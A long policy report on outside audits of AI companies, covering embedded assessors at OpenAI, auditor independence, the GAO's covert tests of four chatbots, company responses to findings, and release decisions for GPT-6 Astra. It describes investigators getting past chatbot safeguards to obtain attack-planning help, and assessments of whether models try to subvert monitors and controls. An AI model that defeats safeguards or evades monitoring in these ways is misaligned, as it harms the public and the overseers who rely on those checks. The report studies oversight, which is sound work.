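| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including cases its own monitors missed | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope |
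| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful outputs.)

The tasks are useful, and some give Apollo more access to a developer than outsiders normally get. Apollo will test four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert OpenAI's controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will see unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data and records of behaviour that monitors flagged. If it can support all four claims, that would be much better evidence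 than a test of the finished model, which mainly tests the second.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from what it publishes, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

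If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. This requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes interviews far less useful for finding things that nobody wrote down.

Thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says that in his last week there outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access. He is not a neutral witness, because according to thezvi OpenAI had dismissed him and two colleagues, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while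 working with outsiders. But the published terms support his main complaint. OpenAI says in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. None of the four tasks is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the central purpose of an organisational audit. Transluce may come closest in a second assessment, which it and OpenAI plan to hold over about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI would provide information for that assessment on how it uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

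## The independence of auditors

When a company redacts the evidence behind an audit, readers have to rely on the auditor's word. That is safer if the auditor would lose nothing by publishing a finding the company dislikes. Few auditors of leading AI companies are in that position, because the companies can usually refuse them access next time.

### Five questions to ask about an auditor

An auditor's independence is easier to check as five separate questions: who selects the auditor, who pays them, who decides what the audit covers, who controls publication, and what personal, financial or career ties the auditor has to the company. An auditor can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

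Transluce, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with the terms for Google DeepMind's outside testers in 2025, which come from a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. That comparison relied partly on the companies' own survey answers.

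| Question | Transluce at OpenAI | Google DeepMind's testers |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee | Google DeepMind, which doesn't name them |
| Who pays? | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Google DeepMind |
| Who sets the questions? | The two agreed the scope, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access | The testers choose their own methods |
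| Who controls publication? | Transluce writes the report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | Google DeepMind's staff rate the severity of the findings and write the report |
| What ties exist? | OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest | Outsiders can't check, because they don't know who the testers are |

Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI meets the standard for independence on pay but not on publication. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it couldn't tell the public if it found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception by that model. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them. It will also publish a list of the access it requested and the access OpenAI refused.

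METR and Redwood Research accepted tighter limits on publication when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

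Ties between evaluators and developers are the hardest part of independence to check because they often don't appear in a contract. An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still own shares that they can't yet sell, and one who hopes to work there later may avoid offending it. A whole organisation can have the same problem. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but it is still harder for an assessor to be independent of a client that might one day buy it.

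### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but auditors could lose their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

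In practice, a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of similar size. One group kept the usual system, and the other had four changes:

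- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

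The researchers also rechecked some plants audited under the usual system, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, often by a small margin. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80 per cent.

Some firms worked under both systems at the same time. Even within the same firm, auditors reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms.

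The new system also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group that had it. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. Roughly 30 per cent of plants filed no audit in a given year, although the rates were similar in the two groups. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

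### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest change to copy, because it requires only money and someone to administer it. Random assignment would be harder, because AI evaluation organisations are far less interchangeable than the auditors in the Gujarat study. In its first year, that study had 42 audit firms, all certified to do the same job. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the world has a few dozen AI evaluation organisations. That is not many fewer, but a group that tests models' knowledge of biology can't simply take over an audit of how a company monitors its agents.

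Rechecks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet by the same method. Some AI findings can be rechecked this way. A second evaluator can rerun a benchmark on a saved checkpoint, which is easier than rechecking a factory because the checkpoint doesn't change between tests. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a company's safeguards would stop a model from sabotaging its work. Two competent teams could honestly disagree, and if their pay depended on matching each other, each might start reporting what it expected the other to report.

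The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could fine or close a plant. Better incentives for AI auditors might make their reports more truthful, but if nobody could penalise the companies, they would have less reason to act on the reports.

### Paying for evaluations

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access to models and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free computing and its work on non-public models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. This incentive could easily be stronger than one created by a fee, since METR can't study unreleased models without the developers' permission.

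METR also said in that disclosure that it doesn't otherwise take money from AI companies or their employees. Its short public statement on assessments doesn't list donors or amounts. Readers would benefit from knowing both, because a donor can also have a financial interest in an AI company.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. Donations have supported them so far, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, consider donations too unpredictable and too small. They propose that leading companies pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $100 billion would contribute $50 million. An independent nonprofit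 would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. A common fund would have removed much of the temptation to ignore them, and it resembles the first two changes in Gujarat. But companies would join voluntarily, so one that disliked its assessments could stop contributing. A compulsory levy would solve this but would require a law.

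The plan would also make assessors rotate between companies after a set period. Gujarat's usual system already had a three-year limit and still produced false reports, so rotation is unlikely to be enough without the other changes.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026, less than a week after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, an industry group published an open letter on how this should work. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want at least five conditions:

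1. **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Companies should embed more than one organisation and let evaluators publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies could redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
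4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and confidence that their funding will continue after an unflattering report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to relevant staff one-to-one.

The first condition is less strict than METR's policy because it allows a company to pay its evaluator a fixed fee. A fixed fee removes the direct reward for a favourable report, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has an incentive to please the company, much as the auditors in Gujarat did. The fourth condition partly addresses this if someone other than the company guarantees the funding.

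Current arrangements often fall short. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also works with a different part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Transluce, whose chief executive signed the letter, says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's.

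Many of the signatories work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from better access and secure funding, so there is reason to examine the conditions carefully. Most of the conditions, however, address problems that have already occurred.

The Forum also has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio used the standard to report that it had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, although OpenAI had agreed to five and AEF-1 suggests that an evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work, and its disclosure let readers know not to treat the result as a full evaluation.

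### Whether limited access is worth accepting

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. Without a legal right to access, a small evaluator that complains too much might lose its next project.

Other critics point to social ties. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Nothing suggests that these relationships changed its findings. But people may soften criticism of a friend's work without noticing, and readers can't measure how much this affects a report.

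Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, says that evaluators need expertise, and that experts will probably have met. METR has adopted a policy of weighing the skills it needs against possible bias. In a field this small, a ban on all personal ties could exclude most qualified evaluators. A ban on holding shares in the company under review would be much less restrictive, since an evaluator can replace an investment more easily than years of experience.

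Evaluators also defend partial access as a start. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes embedding but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The blog thezvi criticizes OpenAI's four agreements but still considers them worthwhile.

Limited access, if disclosed, is usually better than none, because the alternative is to rely entirely on the company. But the company may use a respected evaluator's name to support claims the evaluator never examined. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

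### Trade secrets and control over reports

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two precautions, besides redactions, that companies were discussing in October 2026 to stop evaluators from passing secrets to rivals. Company employees could watch embedded evaluators at work, and evaluators embedded at one developer could be barred from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch could discourage staff from speaking openly. The ban on simultaneous work seems reasonable if enough evaluators are available.

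Confidentiality terms can also hide evidence of risk. Reuters saw a contract that can prevent an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. If the AI company also decides what counts as confidential, it can remove the evidence for an unwelcome finding without disputing the finding.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only redactions of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

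Companies can also influence a report without removing its conclusions. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack, according to a summary of Reuters' findings in RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. But emphasis affects which findings journalists and politicians notice, so an evaluator with editorial control should make the final decision about it.

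### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the company's side of it.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dismissals to a news story in September about the design of GPT-6 Astra. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him as a contractor for the investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

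The two sides disagree about why the researchers lost their jobs:

- **OpenAI** says that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it describes a breach of trust that went beyond what they had made public, and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It later said that all three had broken its policies more than once.
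- **Korbak** says that the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details. Talking to METR was his job, he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- **Balesni** says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.
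- **Wang** says that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she reported it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says that it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence why OpenAI fired the three safety researchers. OpenAI hasn't published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers say it never explained in writing what information they had allegedly mishandled. They may have both broken a rule and annoyed managers by pressing for more openness. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders hadn't seen OpenAI's evidence.

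The effect on other staff matters whatever the motive was. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. If so, auditors will learn less from interviews. The Forum's conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation, but they don't mention protecting employees who talk to evaluators.

In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI has kept the relationship, and included METR among its four assessors in November. But all three researchers regard its agreements with the assessors as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access.

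Their complaint is partly about whom the assessors can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research has a list of approved contacts. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but not an employee who wants to raise a problem privately.

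Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Written rules could name the secrets that employees must not share and allow employees to discuss everything else without asking a manager first.

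## Audits of released systems and how companies respond

Once a product is on sale, outsiders can test it without the company's permission. They need only an account, and no contract limits what they can publish. But they see only what customers see, and the company may not respond to what they find.

### How an outside audit works

Suppose a consumer group suspects that a chatbot writes weaker CVs for women than for men. All the figures in this example are invented.

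1. The auditors open ordinary accounts and pay for the version that most customers use. They start a new conversation for each request and turn off any memory feature, because earlier chats can affect the answers.
2. They write 2,000 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair describe the same work history, and only the name differs.
3. They send the two requests in each pair at about the same time, in random order. If the company changes the product halfway through the audit, the change then affects both groups about equally.
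4. They save every output, with the date and any version name that the product displays.
5. Raters who can't see the names mark whether each CV presents the applicant as a leader. They find that 60 per cent of the men's CVs do, compared with 50 per cent of the women's. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 13.
6. The auditors send the company their requests and results, allow it some time to reply, and publish.
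7. A few months later they test the product again. They use new requests as well as the old ones.

The gap may be smaller in the second test because the company switched to a newer model, rather than because of the audit. The auditors can check for this by testing a rival product both times and leaving it out of their first report. If both products start with a gap of 10 points, and the named product's gap falls to 2 while the rival's falls to 9, the named product has improved by 7 points more than the rival. The interval for that difference is about 1 to 13 points.

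This would suggest that publicity worked, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The auditors probably named the better-known company. That company may have more engineers and more to lose from bad press, and might have fixed the fault even without the publicity. The rival may also have read the report and improved its own product, which would make the audit look less effective than it was. Collecting more CVs wouldn't solve either problem, because the comparison would still involve only two companies.

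### What public access can't settle

An outside audit of a released system tests the finished product, including its filters, so the company can't give auditors a checkpoint that performs better than the one its customers use. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments in early 2026 relied on public products and public information. They consider this work valuable but insufficient, partly because outsiders can't tell whether a company softened or withheld its own negative findings.

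Auditors also can't see most of a released system's settings. The company may send some requests to a cheaper model, change its hidden instructions, or test a new filter on one customer in ten. Two auditors testing on the same afternoon could therefore get different results, both accurate. If a reported fault has disappeared a month later, the auditors can't tell whether the company repaired it, replaced the model, or blocked the requests listed in the report.

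Auditors cannot tell whether the model itself refused a dangerous request or a filter blocked it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends that companies publish results with and without safeguards. It found that companies rarely tested both versions, and that outside evaluators mostly had access only to the version with safeguards.

### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

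In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators chose the four using survey and web-traffic data. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a mass-casualty explosive device and the other two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid.

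The safeguards in all four products responded, for example by refusing requests, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each product in less than 12 hours of testing. They added material from other sources and their own experience, and judged the resulting plans largely viable. The plans also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, physical barriers that the chatbots overlooked, and an attack date when no event was taking place.

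The companies raised some reasonable objections. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. OpenAI said the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from what the investigators added. The audit is good evidence that investigators could defeat the safeguards on four popular products, but weak evidence that the chatbots helped them more than an internet search would have.

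The GAO also acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results couldn't be used to rank the products. It didn't say which chatbot produced which result. It also withheld its prompts and methods, which was sensible because some might still work, but this prevents other researchers from repeating the tests to see whether the companies have fixed the problem.

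All four companies said that they had improved their safeguards or were working on them. OpenAI gave the most specific evidence. It gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests that had produced 325 of the responses the GAO reviewed, and the model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. The GAO did not independently verify this. Replaying old requests may also overstate the new model's safety, because an attacker who gets a refusal will try something else. A better retest would give investigators another 12 hours with the new model and let them adapt their requests to its responses.

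Two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the GAO couldn't determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors. With internal access, the auditors could have checked the companies' logs.

### Legal protection and flaw reports

One of the four companies suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended. A suspension hardly matters to a government agency that has finished its work, but an academic who studies the same product for years could lose a research project. Auditors may need to send automated requests, use multiple accounts and try to get past safeguards, all of which a company's terms of service can forbid. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that this has led to calls for a safe harbour to protect evaluators who act in good faith.

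A company could offer part of this protection by promising to restore such researchers' accounts and not to sue them. Its promise wouldn't bind prosecutors or other companies, so some tests would still need a change in the law, as tests for child sexual abuse imagery did in the UK. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create safe harbours only for auditors who follow established best practices. They also want to ensure that someone remains liable for harm. Both conditions are reasonable, because some of the agent tests described earlier ended in attacks on real organisations.

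A safe harbour would let more people look for faults, but they would also need somewhere to report what they find. A useful report would contain the exact requests and outputs, the date and the type of account. The company would confirm receipt, say whether it could reproduce the fault, and set a date for the repair. The person who found the fault could then test the repair. A channel shared by several developers would be even better, because an attack that works on one model often works on others.

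A company could also use such a channel to hide bad news by requiring permanent silence in return for reading a report. The person reporting should therefore be free to publish after a fixed period, perhaps without the details an attacker would need. If each report also had a public reference number, outsiders could count how many had led to a repair, instead of searching company announcements for evidence as they do now.

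### Harms that companies' own tests overlook

Outsiders can also ask questions that developers haven't asked. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten published self-audits of language models: five by Anthropic, two each by Google and Meta, and one by OpenAI. The self-audits contained 23 evaluations of social bias and discrimination, 14 of which used public benchmarks. In 17 of the evaluations, the developers to some extent assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer, or started from openly harmful material such as hate speech.

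Most people harmed by a model's bias haven't tried to provoke it. The table pairs some of the companies' tests with problems that other researchers found in more ordinary uses of language software.

| What the company tested | What the test could miss |
|---|---|
| Whether the model refuses to write jokes about a Muslim man who uses a wheelchair | The model writes CVs that give women less work experience than men |
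| Whether the model answers "unknown" when asked if Nancy or Donald is bad at maths | The model writes a story in which John is the star student and Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, is struggling |
| How toxic the model's text is, according to scoring software | The software treats people's accounts of racist abuse as toxic |

The second row is the clearest example. The model can pass the multiple-choice test by choosing "unknown", but when a teacher asks for a story about two students, it has to invent both. A stereotype can appear then even if the model avoids it in every test question. No single story proves bias, so an auditor would have to collect many and compare how often each group gets each role.

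The review is small and covers early models, such as GPT-4, PaLM, Llama 2 and Claude 3. It includes only what the companies published. Deciding whether a test "sees red", as Shieh and Monroe-White put it, requires judgement, and some of the counterexamples come from Shieh's own earlier research. The review is therefore better evidence of which kinds of test are missing than of how often today's models cause these harms.

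*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the industry. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 183 evaluation sources that appeared afterwards. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from third parties and 13 entirely from developers. In the other 18, developers reported results for both their own models and other companies' models.

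The researchers scored how well each source covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, differences in performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind data and content moderation. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and performance differences more broadly and rigorously than developers. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas, including bias and environmental impact, it had declined over time.

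Outsiders can partly make up for the decline in reporting on bias, because anyone with an account can collect outputs and compare them, but they can't work out from outputs how much energy a company used in training or what it paid its data labellers. Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report authoritatively on where their data came from, moderation labour, costs and training infrastructure. Developers said in interviews that these disclosures were often a low priority unless they helped with product adoption or regulatory compliance.

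The study measures what developers report, so a decline could mean that they test less or only that they publish less. The two sets of sources also cover different periods, because the search for third-party papers started with 2024, while some of the developers' reports are for older models. The counts exclude joint evaluations with organisations such as METR, which mostly deal with other risks, and so don't describe testing for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

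Third-party auditing also has gaps. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes it as fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places, with few evaluators from the Global South. A fault that mainly affects people in a poorer country may go unnoticed even if anyone there could test for it.

### The Belfer Center's count of company responses

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, is the largest study of whether companies act on outside findings. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports released between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

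Most of these findings didn't require a fix. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning they came from tests of an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to attribute it explicitly. The researchers also found effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

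Companies may have fixed some of the 154 faults without saying so, so the study doesn't show that they ignored 86 per cent of significant findings. They sometimes have good reason to stay silent, since a detailed description of a new filter could help people get round it. If companies had quietly repaired 65 of the 154 faults, they would have acted on about half of the significant findings. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the number of unannounced repairs is closer to 5 or 150.

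The attribution rule also lowers the count. Suppose five research groups each get past a chatbot's biological safeguards, and the company later announces stronger safeguards without mentioning any of the groups. Under a strict reading of the rule, all five findings would lack a response, even though the company acted and the researchers may well have prompted it to. Without the rule, however, a company could claim to have responded to almost any finding by pointing to its next routine update.

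Different coding choices would probably change the percentage less. Two people could disagree about whether a response was "proportionate", but even if the researchers had wrongly rejected 20 real responses, about 75 per cent of the significant findings would still lack one. The findings also aren't independent, since several may concern the same model or weakness, so the 154 may represent far fewer separate decisions by companies.

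Repairs made before release are harder to count. Brundage and colleagues credit government testers in the UK and US with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that companies can use evaluations to test, fix and retest a model before deciding on its release. Findings that testers never publish can't appear among the 1,120, whether or not the company fixed the fault. Companies may therefore respond to private findings at a higher rate than the study's 14 per cent, particularly when they have invited the testers in.

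Some of the findings missing from the study could make companies look worse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns about exit clauses, which let a developer stop an assessment from being published if it goes badly. The public may then learn only that a review took place, and any fault the company kept unpublished this way would be missing from the study too.

A documented response also may not be effective. Some of the 25 documented responses in the study may resemble OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5's safeguards, whose final version the UK AI Security Institute couldn't verify. The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that the public evidence does little to show that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. The count supports that conclusion well, and the conclusion is serious because customers and governments can't rely on repairs they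 can't check.

### Making responses easier to check

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that companies might respond more consistently if AI had similar formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes one such procedure. The company would record how it had responded to a finding and why, and send this record to the verification organisation and the body that supervises it. The verification organisation would then retest the product in the settings where people use it, and check that the fix hadn't caused related faults. With the CV-writing chatbot, for example, it might find that the gap between men and women had closed but that CVs for older applicants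 had become worse.

The company and the supervising body would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. The statement should also say which faults the company had repaired and whether the verifier had confirmed each repair, which readers now have to guess.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators could also recommend a repair period and retest the product when it ends. A detailed public report would help readers judge whether the promised repairs were adequate, but it would take longer to prepare and could expose weaknesses the company hadn't yet fixed. The evaluator could publish a short warning first and the details after the retest. If a product already on sale has a severe fault, the repair period should be short, because people can exploit the fault while the company works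 on a fix.

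## From findings to a release decision

Before a launch, a developer can act on a finding without disturbing customers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have a safety framework, a written policy that sets out which findings should lead to stronger safeguards or a delay. These policies leave a lot to the companies' own judgement.

### Thresholds, safeguards and remaining risk

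The industry's usual sequence, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes it for the large developers that belong to the Forum, has three steps:

1. The developer tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help substantially with making a biological weapon.
2. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and tests how well they work.
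3. The developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the release it has in mind.

If the risk is too high for a full release, the developer can start with a smaller group of users, restrict what the model will do, or delay the release. If the model is already on sale, the developer can withdraw it. Outsiders can help at every step. For example, the Forum suggests that they rerun tests whose results fall close to a threshold, where a small error could change what the developer has to do.

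OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three capability areas: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

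A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Neither condition contains a number, so OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection is enough.

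OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model unless the work met stricter security controls. The pause was sensible because further tests took more than three weeks, during which the model would otherwise have run under weaker controls.

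OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra later scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, that had become public only between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unknown flaws during the test. In separate tests led by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

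The expert tests are more convincing than ExploitBench, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems and ExploitBench mostly tests known flaws. The expert tests also show why a numerical threshold would be hard to maintain. If OpenAI had set the threshold at 90 per cent on ExploitBench, it would have had to defend a limit based on a test it no longer trusted.

### Safety cases

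Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. The developer can do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer makes a specific claim, breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions and conditions under which the argument holds. If a condition changes, for instance because the model is given internet access, the developer has to make the argument again.

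OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra fit this form fairly well. Its main claim was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This depended on two smaller claims:

- **Criminals can't use the model for serious attacks.** Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had classifiers to block harmful requests, and it restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.
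- **The model won't launch such attacks itself.** When an automated reviewer blocked an action in OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to get round it. Monitors would also watch the model's reasoning and actions, and stop anything that looked unauthorised.

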